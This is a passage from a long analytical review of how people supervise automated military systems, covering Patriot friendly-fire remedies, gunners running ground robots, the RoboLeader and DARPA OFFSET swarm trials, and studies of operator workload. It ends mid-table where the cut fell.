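With these made-up numbers, the crew should hold fire under the broad criteria and shoot under the narrow ones. The crew could not do this calculation in a minute, and they did not choose the criteria. The people who programmed the computer before the war could have done the calculation for them.

### Which remedies would have helped?

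The proposed remedies look less general when set against both accidents. The judgments below assume that Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is correct.

| Remedy | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Working IFF | Yes, according to the Board | No, because a false track has no transponder |
| Good links to headquarters | Probably | No, headquarters shared the mistake |
| Operator consent before each launch | Probably not, since the crew chose to fire | Probably, since the officer did not mean to fire |
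| Training on false alarms | Perhaps, if the crew had waited | Perhaps, if someone had questioned the track |

Better identification is the most valuable fix because it gives the crew evidence from outside their own radar. The Defense Science Board called for finding and fixing the Mode 4 problems and for safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Tornado crew did not know their transponder was broken, so they could not follow the procedure for a broken one. After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command asked for an IFF check on every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

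Operating modes changed first, but the first attempt went badly, and the standby arrangement was in place when the F/A-18 was lost. The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires the operator to consent to each engagement, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). This is better because making the system ready to fire no longer causes it to fire. It also fits Heath Ruff's drone experiments, whose results favoured management by consent. But requiring consent doesn't give the operator any new information on which to base the decision.

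After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Hawley says there is often too little time to get that permission when a ballistic missile is incoming. Patriot units did not fire again during the war. By luck, there were no more ballistic missile attacks either, so it is unknown whether units could have fired in time under the rule.

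The Army also tested a larger battalion-level command post, modelled on a warship's combat information centre, to take over firing decisions from two people in a van. The extra people could help if they have other sources of information. But consulting them takes time, and the F/A-18 shootdown shows that several people can all be wrong.

Training is harder to judge because the Army never fully tried it. Instructors improved the courses by including situations like those of 2003 and teaching crews how to question a classification. But by 2017 the courses were not much longer, and Hawley said crews still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. His team had demonstrated a programme of repeated practice on difficult cases, with good results in one operational unit, but there was little follow-up. When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, simulated friendly-fire incidents were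 still too frequent. This shows that the training of the time was inadequate, but it doesn't show that training can't work. Hawley has become doubtful, though, and no longer knows what "adequately trained" would mean for this kind of supervision.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper that names Patriot among its examples, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and calls for certification before the military awards a contract. Weapon Safe shows that some conditions can change later, but it took deaths to bring about that change, and Patriot had already been in service for about two decades.

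### Mass attacks

All these remedies give people more say over each shot, which is difficult when there are many shots to take. Suppose 30 drones and missiles arrive over two minutes and a crew needs 20 seconds to judge each one. The crew can judge only six, so the system must either let the other 24 through or fire at them without waiting for the crew. Hawley accepts this and supports near-autonomous operation against large missile salvos. He also warns that operators who trust the automation too little can be overwhelmed. The Defense Science Board expected later wars to bring missiles and aircraft at the same time, which is especially difficult because the missiles call for automatic fire and the aircraft may be friendly.

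The US Navy had a similar experience in the Red Sea, where its ships spent months defending against Houthi drones and missiles from Yemen. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that both aviators ejected safely. There was also a near miss with another aircraft. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes both events to many problems, some of them systemic, and describes how the deployments strained ships' combat information centres.

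The Army wanted to give Patriot a larger team, like the one in a cruiser's combat information centre. The Gettysburg had such a team and still fired on its own side, so a larger team clearly doesn't rule out friendly fire. One accident isn't enough to tell whether such teams make fewer mistakes than two people in a van would in the same conditions. That would require counting the friendly aircraft the teams correctly left alone, as well as the drones they stopped.

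People make most of the useful decisions about a mass attack before it begins, such as which flight profiles count as threats, which corridors are closed to fire, and when to switch automatic mode on and off. According to Arms Control Today, six of the missiles Iraq launched in 2003 drew no fire because of where they were expected to land. A rule against firing at such missiles saves interceptors and spares the crew a decision. But the person at the console is then supervising choices someone else made, possibly months before, and may have to recognise within a minute that they no longer fit the situation.

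The Patriot crews at least saw the apparent threat to themselves on the same screen as the rest of their work, whereas soldiers who control robots from an armoured vehicle may have to look away from the screen to spot a threat to themselves.

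## Vehicle crews who run robots while guarding themselves

In the early 2000s, the US Army planned to replace its tanks with lighter vehicles, each with a crew of three (a commander, a driver and a gunner). Each platoon of three vehicles would also have a robot vehicle, but no dedicated operator for it. One of the platoon's nine soldiers would have to run it, and all nine already had work that kept their crews alive.

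In a 2005 computer model of crew workload, the gunner was overloaded least often and so seemed the best choice to operate the robot. But the modelled gunner sometimes stopped looking for targets in order to deal with the robot, and was consistently overloaded when driving it by remote control. The Army Research Laboratory then ran three simulator experiments, led by Jessie Chen, in which people did the gunner's and robot operator's jobs at the same time.

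### One gunner and one robot

In the first experiment in *The Effects On Operator Performance And Workload When Gunnery And Robotic Control* (Joyner, 2006), 20 university students worked at two screens. One showed the view from their own vehicle during a 15-minute drive, in which they had to shoot ten enemy targets and report ten neutral ones, such as civilians. The other showed the view from a ground robot elsewhere. About every 33 seconds, a synthetic voice asked a question, such as which direction an enemy was from the robot, or whether a radio call sign was one they had to remember.

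The students did the gunnery alone and then with a robot at three levels of autonomy:

- **Watching:** the robot drove itself without stopping, and the student reported any targets in its video.
- **Semi-autonomous:** the robot drove itself and stopped to scan for targets. The student checked the images, marked targets on a map and sent reports.
- **Remote driving:** the student steered the robot with a joystick, looked for targets, and did the same map work and reports.

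| | Gunnery alone | Watching | Semi-autonomous | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found around own vehicle (of 20) | 13.6 | 12.2 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| Score on spoken questions | 92.5% | 92.1% | 85.5% | 85.9% |
| Workload (NASA Task Load Index) | 22 | 29 | 36 | 43 |

The students lost about a tenth of their gunnery targets when they watched the robot's video, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. They lost about a quarter when they ran a semi-autonomous robot and nearly a third when they drove a robot themselves.

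Students also did worse with the robots when they added gunnery. They found 80.1% of the semi-autonomous robot's targets when running it was their only task, but 67.5% when they also handled gunnery. The average number of checkpoints they got through, out of six, fell from 5.4 to 4.35. With remote driving, target detection fell from 81.9% to 74.2%, a drop too small to rule out chance.

When the robot drove itself instead of being driven remotely, students' gunnery improved by an average of only 0.65 of a target, probably because they still had to study the images, mark the map and send the reports. They also found only 35% of the targets along the semi-autonomous robot's route, compared with 52% when they drove it. Joyner suspects that they stopped watching the video between scans and waited for the software to alert them.

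With the semi-autonomous robot, one person found about 73% of what a gunner alone would have found. Combining the drops in detection and checkpoints suggests that the same person also did about 68% of a robot operator's work. The total, roughly 1.4 people's work from one person, could support the case for smaller crews. However, the gunner's missed detections are more serious, because missing a nearby threat can mean losing the vehicle, its crew and control of the robot, whereas a robot that finds fewer targets gives the platoon a poorer picture.

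The students were not soldiers, the robot's targets stood still, and nobody was tired or in danger. A gunner who might be killed would perhaps look up more often and neglect the robot instead. That would change which task is done worse, but the gunner still couldn't watch the robot's display and the vehicle's surroundings at the same time.

Joyner tested the students' spatial ability, which includes how well they can work out directions from another viewpoint. Students with high scores found 14.7 gunnery targets when doing gunnery alone and 11.0 when also running the semi-autonomous robot, while those with low scores found 12.2 and 8.8. High scorers found more targets while watching a robot's video (14.0) than low scorers found with no robot. Selecting operators by spatial ability could therefore help, although both groups found over three fewer targets when they had to run the robot.

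### Threats do not wait in a queue

According to Joyner, the losses occur because both jobs depend on sight. An operator can listen to the radio while scanning a treeline, but can't look at the treeline and a robot's video at the same time.

The simulator made this easier than it would be in a vehicle, because its two screens were about six degrees apart, whereas in combat the threat may be behind the vehicle. Earlier research that Joyner cites suggests that people may respond more slowly once displays are more than roughly seven degrees apart.

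The two jobs also differ in what happens when nobody attends to them. A robot stuck in a ditch can usually wait two minutes for help, but an enemy soldier with a rocket launcher will fire whether or not the operator is ready. Fan-out treats waiting as lost time, which makes sense for a stuck robot but ignores the danger of responding late to an attack.

Suppose, for illustration, that local watch takes 40% of an operator's time. If performance drops once the operator is busy more than 70% of the time, as the missile research suggested, that leaves 30% for robots.

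| | No local watch | Local watch takes 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Time available for robots | 70% | 30% |
| Robots that need two minutes of help after ten minutes alone | 4 | 1 |
| Robots that need two minutes of help after two minutes alone | 1 | 0 |

Keeping watch takes less than half of the operator's time, but it cuts the number of the more independent robots they can supervise from four to one. The operator still needs 30% of their time spare, so all the time spent on watch comes out of the time for robots.

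Even one robot may be too many, depending on how the operator divides time between helping it and watching for attackers. Suppose an attacker is visible for 20 seconds before firing. An operator who helps the robot for two minutes without looking up will miss any attacker who appears in the first 100 seconds. If the robot needs this help once every 12 minutes, and the operator watches the surroundings the rest of the time, about one attacker in seven will fire unseen.

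Alternatively, the operator can look up for four seconds in every ten. Then no attacker goes unwatched for 20 seconds, but the robot's two-minute job takes about 200 seconds, plus the time needed to find the right place on the screen after each glance. Both operators spend two minutes working on the robot, so measuring that time would not show which of them was safer.

### When the alerts are wrong

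One way around this is to have software watch for threats and warn the gunner through another sense. Chen's group tried a belt with eight vibrating units that buzzed on the side of the body facing the target. *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance of Gunner’s and Robotic* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) reports that reliable alerts in the group's second experiment significantly improved gunnery, work with the robot and answers to the spoken questions. When participants had both the belt and a visual display, 65% said they relied mainly on the vibrations.

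But the alerts covered only hostile targets, and participants noticed fewer neutral targets when they had the alerts. They probably looked at the gunnery screen only when the belt alerted them. A gunner who does this in combat could fail to see civilians near a target, or an attacker the software doesn't recognise.

Real alert systems are also sometimes wrong, so the third experiment gave 24 students systems that were right only 60% of the time. Half of the students had a system that flagged all ten hostile targets but also raised eight false alarms, so they could trust it only when it gave no alert. The other half could trust every alert, but their system flagged only two of the ten targets.

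| Hostile targets found | Watching a robot | Semi-autonomous robot | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts with false alarms | 78% | 55% | 64% |
| Alerts that missed targets | 61% | 53% | 50% |

The system in the first row pointed to every hostile target, yet students still failed to find 22% to 45% of them. Warnings help only if the operator believes them and has time to act.

Chen and Terrence used a questionnaire to measure students' attentional control, meaning how well they thought they could concentrate and switch between tasks. Students with low scores did better with the false alarms than with the missed targets, and students with high scores did the opposite. The same pattern appeared in the students' work with the robot.

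Chen and Terrence's explanation is that people who find multitasking hard rely on the alerts, which works only when the alerts cover every threat. They think people who are confident at multitasking trust their own scanning and tend to ignore a system that is often wrong. This is plausible, but the two groups reported similar trust in the alerts, and there were only about six people in each combination of alert type and attentional control. The experiment also had no condition without alerts, so it can't show whether the alerts helped. An earlier review that Chen and Terrence cite estimated that alerts have to be more than about 70% reliable to be better than none.

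If the result holds up, it creates a problem for the Army. Designers have good reason to make threat alerts sensitive, because a false alarm wastes a few seconds while a missed attacker may kill the crew. Joyner recommends choosing operators with good spatial ability and attentional control, but people with good attentional control did worse with false alarms. An adjustable alert threshold might be better than one setting for everyone, but researchers would first have to test it on more than a few students.

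### A software assistant for eight robots

Alerts take over part of the job of watching the vehicle's surroundings. The alternative is to reduce the work that the robots create. Chen's group tried this with RoboLeader, a program that plans routes for a whole team of robots. If a road is blocked, RoboLeader plans a detour that returns the robot to its original route as soon as possible, so it still searches most of its area. RoboLeader can also send a robot to an urgent location and then back to its earlier destination. The operator accepts or changes each new route.

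Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2010) tested the RoboLeader program on 30 people, half of whom had to plan new routes themselves. Everyone did one mission with four robots and one with eight. The robots searched a simulated area for ten insurgents and ten roadside bombs, which the operators had to spot in the robots' video. An obstacle or new intelligence forced a change of route six times in each mission.

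| | 4 robots | 8 robots | 4 robots with RoboLeader | 8 robots with RoboLeader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurgents found (of 10) | 6.7 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Bombs found (of 10) | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Situation awareness score | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Workload | 67 | 71 | 61 | 67 |

RoboLeader cut the average mission time by about 13%, from 23.8 minutes to 20.7, which could matter to a crew that has to stay near the enemy until its robots finish. But it did not significantly improve detection or situation awareness, or significantly reduce workload.

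Operators did worse with eight robots than with four, whether or not they had the RoboLeader assistant. They found about three fewer of the 20 targets, knew less about what the robots were doing, and reported a higher workload. RoboLeader could plan all eight routes, but operators still had to watch eight video streams, which suggests that watching the video limited them more than planning the routes did.

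The assistant may also have made people less watchful. People with the assistant enlarged individual video streams significantly less often, which Chen and colleagues interpret as complacency. However, people who enlarged more streams did not find significantly more targets, so some of that effort may have been wasted.

A later RoboLeader study by Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2011) did find that people reported significantly higher workload without the assistant, so the evidence on whether it makes the job feel easier is mixed.

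In *Human-agent teaming for robot management in multitasking environments*, Chen, Quinn and colleagues (2013) had participants manage the routes of their own vehicle, one aerial robot and one ground robot while staying aware of their immediate surroundings. This is closer to a vehicle crew's job than the 2010 experiment, in which nobody had to guard a vehicle. Even with only two robots, it is a more relevant test for a crew than supervising eight robots from a safe room.

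### Robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson and Fort Hood

When the Army tried armed ground robots with serving soldiers, it modified Bradley infantry fighting vehicles as control vehicles, each with a driver, a gunner and four soldiers in the rear who would run two robots between them, according to the U.S. Army's *Soldiers to operate armed robotic vehicles from upgraded Bradleys*. That is two operators per robot, or three soldiers per robot counting the driver and gunner. The driver and gunner looked after the vehicle, so the four in the rear could concentrate on their screens.

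The first soldier experiment took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in the summer of 2020, with two control vehicles and four robots. Roque reports in *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment* that the robots were stand-ins built on the chassis of the M113, an older armoured personnel carrier. They carried machine guns and 360-degree cameras.

*Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* (Lacdan, 2020) quotes Brigadier General Richard Coffman, who led the Army's work on new combat vehicles, as calling the robots' ability to spot enemies "exceptional". Soldiers could control the robots from up to 2,000 metres away, but had trouble reaching that distance in dense forest. The range affects the crew's safety as well as their scouting, because it determines how close the control vehicle must be to the enemy. Many anti-tank missiles can hit a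 vehicle from more than 2,000 metres away.

The soldiers' comments suggest why each robot needed so much attention. Sergeant Matthew Morris said operators couldn't see down steep slopes, where a robot might overturn. An Army engineering director said the sensors couldn't distinguish a shallow puddle from one eight feet deep. A robot with these weaknesses needs frequent help, which leaves its operator little time for anything else.

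Sergeant Scott Conklin said a two-person crew could handle the extra workload, but that the frantic pace of working with the all-round cameras made the robots hard to operate. The cameras probably help a crew notice threats, but somebody has to watch the video. Lacdan gives no figures for missed threats or workload, so these comments can help identify problems but can't establish how many robots a crew can run.

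In 2022, the Army held a larger experiment at Fort Hood, Texas, with six control vehicles and 12 robots. This tripled the number of vehicles, but each control vehicle still had two robots on average. The experiment also added a live opponent. Aliotta (2022), in *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making*, reports that soldiers from another cavalry regiment played the enemy during reconnaissance and security missions.

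According to Aliotta, the Army learned at Fort Carson that a two-person crew could shoot, move and communicate, but that technology had to reduce the mental burden during long operations. The Army also wanted more reliable control links, steadier sensors and weapons, and robots that could move by themselves. The students in the gunner experiments worked in 15-minute sessions, far too short to show how hours of this work would affect a crew.

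By 2022, some soldiers were talking about reducing crews and sending one robot on a dangerous mission instead. That may well protect the soldiers who stay behind, but if a smaller crew has to run the robot and guard its own vehicle, it faces the same conflict as the students. A fair estimate of the reduction in crew would have to count everyone on guard.

At the time of the Fort Hood experiment, the Army hoped to introduce the final version as soon as 2028. The program's status in 2026 is unconfirmed. The Bradley's planned replacement, the XM-30, is a separate project, but the Army wants it to operate with or without a crew. Feickert and Holcombe, in *The U.S. Army's XM-30 Mechanized Infantry Combat Vehicle*, report that the first prototypes have been delivered for testing in autumn 2026. They also say Congress may want to examine whether the vehicle will have its own protection against drones.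 If it doesn't, someone on board will also have to watch for them.

### Operators on foot

A soldier on foot who controls a robot has the same problem without the armour. In *Robotic Autonomous Systems*, Tharrett, Pittaluga and colleagues (2020) studied equipment for special operations troops to direct robots and drones in the field. They warn that a cumbersome interface "removes the operator from the battlefield", although the soldier is still physically there and can be shot while looking at the screen.

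Tharrett and colleagues recommend using sound and touch as well as sight, and adapting the information to each operator. The vibrating belt supports the general idea, since it gave students a direction without making them look at another display. However, those students sat in a laboratory, and someone running or crawling with heavy equipment may find a vibration harder to notice.

The simplest precaution is for another soldier to stand guard, but this changes the control ratio. If a hypothetical operator with four drones needs a full-time guard, the ratio drops from one soldier for every four drones to one soldier for every two drones. If the guard would have been there anyway to protect the rest of the squad, the arrangement may require few extra personnel. The vehicle experiments can't show how often an operator on foot would need a guard.

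A guard can watch for attackers but can't reduce the number of decisions the operator must make for the robots. If each robot needs its own instructions, a larger team of robots will keep the operator looking at the screen for longer. Group command, in which one order directs many robots, might avoid this.

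## DARPA's trial of one commander with about a hundred robots

In November 2021, one person in a virtual-reality headset sent dozens of drones and ground robots through a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. The exercise was a large-scale test of group command and the last of six field experiments in DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) program. According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021), the agency envisioned small infantry units with large teams of air and ground robots.

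The U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* quotes an estimate that scouting the same site without such a team would probably take more than a company, which usually has 100 to 200 soldiers. Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman each led a team of contractors in the program. Roque reported in *DARPA hosting final drone swarm demo in November* that both would try to have one operator control more than 200 drones.

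In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the Raytheon team, to which they belonged, and answered the title's question "Yes!" Their study is the strongest evidence for one person directing very large numbers of robots, because the robots moved among real buildings, in real weather, for hours at a time. How far it applies to combat depends on what the commander had to do and how many of the robots were real.

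### One order for many robots

The robots were small and cheap, at roughly $750 to $3,900 each. Their mission was to search the town for information, find a high-value target and secure it. Printed tags stood in for everything the robots had to find, including civilians, enemy fighters and explosives. Some tags had a Bluetooth beacon that could "neutralize" a robot that came too close. A neutralized robot had to stop its task until a medic revived it.

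Much of the commander's work took place before the mission, when the team wrote a plan and tested it in a simulator. The plan consisted of tactics, which are ready-made behaviours such as surveying the outside of a building, exploring its interior or cordoning off an area. During the mission, the commander started each part of the plan by pressing a virtual button. One button might send a large group of robots to the west side of town.

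When the robots found something unexpected, the commander could order a new tactic, for example by pointing at a building and choosing "Surveil". Software called the dispatcher then picked nearby robots with the right equipment, such as drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. Each robot planned its own route and avoided obstacles. The commander could also pick individual robots, which gave more control but took longer.

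In the Oregon State University interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams compares these tactics to the plays a quarterback calls in American football. The quarterback chooses a play and adjusts it to the weather and the other team, but doesn't tell each teammate where to put their feet.

The headset showed the town as a three-dimensional model that the commander could turn, move and enlarge with hand controllers. Adams and colleagues chose this over a flat map because the robots worked at different heights, on the sides of buildings and inside them. Each robot's icon showed its battery level, connection, equipment and current task, and robots carrying out the same tactic had the same colour. Sounds announced important events such as the loss of a robot, and the software showed only the most relevant tags unless the commander asked for more.

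The commander didn't watch live video. The team had tried it in earlier exercises, but the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and robots often lost their connection. At Fort Campbell the robots did the searching, which helps explain how one person could direct so many. People in the RoboLeader experiment had to search every robot's video, and they did worse with eight robots than with four.

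The robots also handled routine problems, such as low batteries. The drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so if 81 drones each flew for 15 minutes, one would have to come back about every 11 seconds. A commander who had to recall and replace each one would have no time for anything else. Software sent drones home automatically and could send a replacement to continue the task.

A simple formula shows what group command saves and what it doesn't. Suppose the commander gives $g$ group orders an hour, each taking $t_g$ minutes, and each of $n$ robots needs individual help $e$ times an hour for $t_e$ minutes. The commander's work in each hour is

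$$W = g\,t_g + n\,e\,t_e$$

minutes. The first term does not have to grow with the number of robots, but the second does. For illustration, ten orders of 1.5 minutes take 15 minutes. If each of 100 robots needs a minute of help once every four hours, that adds 25 minutes, and the commander is busy for 40 minutes of the hour. If each robot needs that help every hour, the total is 115 minutes and the job is impossible. Group command therefore raises fan-out only while the robots solve nearly all of their own problems.

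### Two commanders and their sensors

Both commanders in the study had helped develop the system. They had been on the project since October 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Adams and colleagues say that a team member had to command the swarm because of its size, the unfinished technology, the cost and the safety risks. That is reasonable for an early field trial, but it means the results show what experts can do with their own system. Airforce Technology's report that operators directed the swarm successfully "with very little training" does not describe these two commanders.

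The team worked 20 shifts, and the researchers collected workload data in 12 of them. Eight of those 12 took place at the training site. Rain moved the other four to a hotel conference room, where the commanders directed only virtual robots.

During each shift, the commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter measured the noise in the room. Neural networks used these signals to estimate mental, physical, listening and speaking workload. The researchers combined these estimates with a value for visual workload to get an overall score every five seconds, on a scale where 60 or more counted as overload. The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes, but an overload lasting two minutes could easily fall between two ratings.

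Adams and colleagues took the neural networks from an earlier laboratory experiment, in which people supervised one simulated aircraft. They acknowledge that this was a very different job, but conditions at Fort Campbell changed too much from shift to shift for them to model the commander's work in advance, and the earlier experiment was the closest match they had.

They had no measurement of visual workload at all, because the headset contained no eye tracker and the commander couldn't wear a separate one underneath. The microphone data were also missing from six of the 12 shifts, and the noise meter kept failing. The researchers replaced the missing noise readings with random values based on the good ones. For vision and missing speech, they used average values from the model of the earlier experiment:

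$$\text{Workload} = 100 \times \frac{\text{measured parts} + \text{filled-in parts}}{70.4}$$

The highest total in that model is 70.4. The model uses an average value for visual workload, on the reasoning that leaving vision out would make the total too low, while assuming the maximum would make it too high, since a person is unlikely to be overloaded in every way at once. An average is a sensible compromise for a whole shift, but it can't show when visual work becomes too much, because it stays the same whether the commander is searching a crowded map or waiting for a restart.

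### When the commanders were overloaded

Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 were at or above the overload threshold. That is 3.1%, or about half an hour in 17 hours. (Adams and colleagues also give 3.19%, which is what you get by dividing by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of all the usable ones.)

Overload did not always rise with the number of robots. The table shows seven of the 12 shifts, with the share of overload calculated from the published counts.

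| Shift | Robots available | Commander | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 13:00 (hotel) | 80 virtual | A | 0.9% |
| 11 November, 15:00 (hotel) | 26 virtual | A | 9.5% |
| 14 November | About 90 real, plus virtual | A | 0.5% |
| 16 November (visitors' day) | 91 real, with 30 virtual added later | B | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | 81 real and 30 virtual, or up to 125 virtual | B | 6.1% |
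| 17 November, 14:00 | 31 real | A | 0% |
| 18 November, 10:00 | 27 real | B | 2.3% |

The highest share of overload came in a session run from a hotel room with 26 virtual robots. The same commander had directed 80 virtual robots two hours earlier with almost no overload, so something other than swarm size must have caused the difference. With only two commanders, it is also hard to tell whether workload depended on the person or the task. Commander B had higher workload estimates on average and was in charge on both of the hardest days at the site.

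On visitors' day, the team wanted to launch every working robot at once and keep as many moving as possible while DARPA's guests watched. In those first 35 minutes, 16.2% of the workload estimates showed overload, compared with 4.7% for the rest of the shift. Robots blocked one another over the launch area, and tags quickly neutralized many of those that got away. A commander would normally have waited for the blocked robots to clear on their own. With visitors watching, commander B stepped in early with extra orders, issuing 14 tactics in one two-minute period.

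The longest overload, based on estimates of the commander's mental workload, came the next day and lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. The mobile network connecting the robots kept failing, and the team was restarting the system with 30 virtual robots. Meanwhile, the commander was trying to give orders that the system did not carry out. A commander can be overloaded even when hardly any robots are moving, which would be a problem in a war where the enemy jams communications.

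The commanders' comments also suggest that broken automation was a bigger problem than the size of the swarm. Commander A reported feeling "red lined" when the dispatcher could not be trusted to choose robots. In some shifts it mixed real and virtual robots, and the commander had to pick out the virtual ones by hand, knowing that launching a real drone by mistake could endanger the safety crew. The commander described "flying blind" at another point, when the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date.

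Adams gives a slightly more positive account in the Oregon State University interview, where she says she asked the commanders if they had ever felt unable to continue and they said no. Both accounts can be true, because a commander can feel "red lined" and still be able to continue. But that commander can also make worse decisions, which the published results don't measure.

Adding a second commander had mixed effects. In the final shift, the two divided the town between them. Commander A was not overloaded and said the arrangement lowered the workload. Commander B, whose workload the researchers did not measure in that shift, said it increased because the two had to talk more and work out whose order had caused something near the boundary. Coordination also added work for Porat's drone teams.

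### How many of the robots were real?

On visitors' day, the commander deployed 74 different real robots in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The total reached 103 only after the team added 30 virtual robots. Both totals count every robot the commander used during the period, so fewer were moving at any one moment.

The next day, one commander had more than 100 robots, all virtual, on tasks at the same time, and the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range. The virtual robots looked and worked much like real ones to the commander, so this was a fair test of whether one person can follow a hundred icons on a map. But they never blocked one another and always carried out their orders, so the result shows little about what happens when things go wrong.

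Real robots caused more trouble. Later in the same shift, with wind gusting to 28 miles an hour, drones of one older type began crashing soon after launch. Teammates asked the commander to recall the remaining drones of that type, but the commander had no position data and could not recall them until the connection returned.

C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reported that one operator on the Raytheon team controlled 130 physical and 30 simulated drones. No single-commander shift in Adams and colleagues' results matches that. The closest is the final shift, for which the team prepared 140 real and 50 virtual robots, but two commanders were in charge and they deployed 110 between them. The claim could refer to one of the shifts without workload data. It could also count robots that were ready to launch rather than robots that someone was supervising.

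### Does the evidence support the "Yes!"?

The trial indicates that an expert who helped build the system can direct dozens of real robots, and probably about a hundred, if the robots operate autonomously and someone else manages everything around them. That is a narrower conclusion than the study's title suggests.

The commander had help. Other team members prepared the robots, swapped batteries, watched for safety hazards, ran the dispatcher and walked through the launch area to revive neutralized drones. The experimenter passed on radio messages. Another teammate had the job of telling the commander which plans and tactics to start, so the commander was not making all the decisions alone. Adams and colleagues don't give a total for these helpers. The ratio of one commander to a hundred robots therefore leaves them out, just as the ratio of one pilot to four Predators left out the four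 sensor operators. Some of the helpers were there only because this was an experiment, but a combat unit would still need people to charge batteries and repair robots.

More importantly, the printed tags let software distinguish civilians from enemies immediately by looking up a number. Nobody had to decide whether a blurry figure was carrying a rifle or a shovel. The Predator crew over Uruzgan spent more than three hours on that kind of question with one aircraft. If 50 robots each found one ambiguous person an hour, and judging each person took two minutes, the commander would have 100 minutes of work every hour, even if one order could move the whole swarm.

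DARPA used tags so that the teams could concentrate on making the swarm larger. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognize real objects would make more mistakes, and that those mistakes, or a few live video feeds for checking them, might increase the workload. They can't say by how much, because that would depend on the sensors, the display and the mission.

The commander was also safe. Tags could disable the robots, but nobody attacked the room where the commander stood wearing a headset that covered both eyes. A commander who also had to protect themselves would need to take the headset off to look around or rely completely on guards. Adams and colleagues assume a dedicated command centre near the battle, so they did not set out to test a commander under threat. But DARPA hoped infantry units would use these swarms, and many of those units will not have a quiet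 room to command from.

Nobody measured the commander's visual workload, so the researchers used the average from the one-aircraft experiment. The conclusion that the commander was usually not overloaded is sensitive to that value. During the visitors' 35 minutes, the average estimate of total workload was 54.9, with a standard deviation of 5.0. If the estimates were normally distributed, about 15% would be above the overload threshold of 60, close to the 16.2% the researchers found. If the commander's real visual workload was high enough to add five points to the total, nearly half the estimates would count as overload, and if it was low enough to subtract five points, only about 2% would.

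The workload estimates can also be too high, because stress raises heart rate and breathing, which the software can count as physical work. At 10:43 on visitors' day, as an overload spell of more than three minutes began, the software estimated physical workload at 63 out of 100, while the commander rated it at 34. Adams and colleagues agree that the commander was not moving enough to justify the higher figure. Stress may therefore account for some of the estimated overload. The estimates probably show when the job got harder more reliably than how often it became too hard.

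Even a perfect measure of workload wouldn't show how well the commander did. Adams and colleagues say the commanders completed their missions, but their results don't show how many tags the swarm missed, or whether one commander with 50 robots, or two with 50 each, would have found more. Adams's description of the work in the interview, as a first step towards getting more data, is more accurate than "Yes!"

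### When one missing drone matters

Group command works partly because nobody has to follow each robot. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people do have to follow each one. Their 34 online participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, in four colours, flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants then had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

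The researchers tested whether one clip affected the workload people reported for the next. Sixteen people saw the number of drones stay the same or change by two between clips, and another 18 saw changes of up to 16. Compared with when the number stayed constant, people generally rated their workload the same or lower after a small increase and the same or higher after a small decrease. Ten drones, for example, tended to feel harder after twelve than after eight. Hunt and colleagues interpret this as workload left over from the harder clip.

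A simpler possible explanation is that people tend to give a rating close to the one they gave a few seconds earlier. This would produce the same pattern without any leftover strain. It would also fit the accuracy results, which small changes barely affected.

Large changes had a different effect. When the number of drones jumped by eight, people were less accurate than when they had already been watching that number, and when it fell by eight, they were more accurate. The differences in workload ratings disappeared. Hunt and colleagues suspect that a big change makes people reset mentally, and suggest that designers add drones a few at a time where possible. This is only partly possible in combat, because the commander can stagger a launch but the enemy decides how many drones disappear at once.

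These results don't contradict the Fort Campbell trial, because the tasks were so different. The commander at Fort Campbell did not have to notice that a drone had vanished, since the display counted the available vehicles and a sound announced each neutralized one. Hunt and colleagues say that software could often flag a failed drone and that people would spend more of their time assigning tasks and handling new problems. But the automatic warning depends on a working connection. When the position data at Fort Campbell were half a minute old, the commander's display was inaccurate and he or she could not see the swarm directly.

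### Map tables and typed orders

Some newer interfaces are designed to let the operator switch between the whole group and one troublesome drone. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a map table in mixed reality, which places a three-dimensional model in the operator's view of the actual room. The operator can watch the whole fleet inspect buildings, zoom in on one drone, and then fly it by hand or change its route while the others continue by themselves.

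An early version of the display automatically zoomed in on the selected drone, turned the map and followed the drone. Pilots who tried it said they lost track of the rest of the mission, so the researchers replaced this with a gentler zoom.

Six experienced pilots used the final version in a simulator with 5, 10 and 15 drones. They had seven minutes to inspect as much of five buildings as they could, while dealing with lost GPS signals, possible collisions and drones that needed to recharge. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots about the mission and the drones.

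| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
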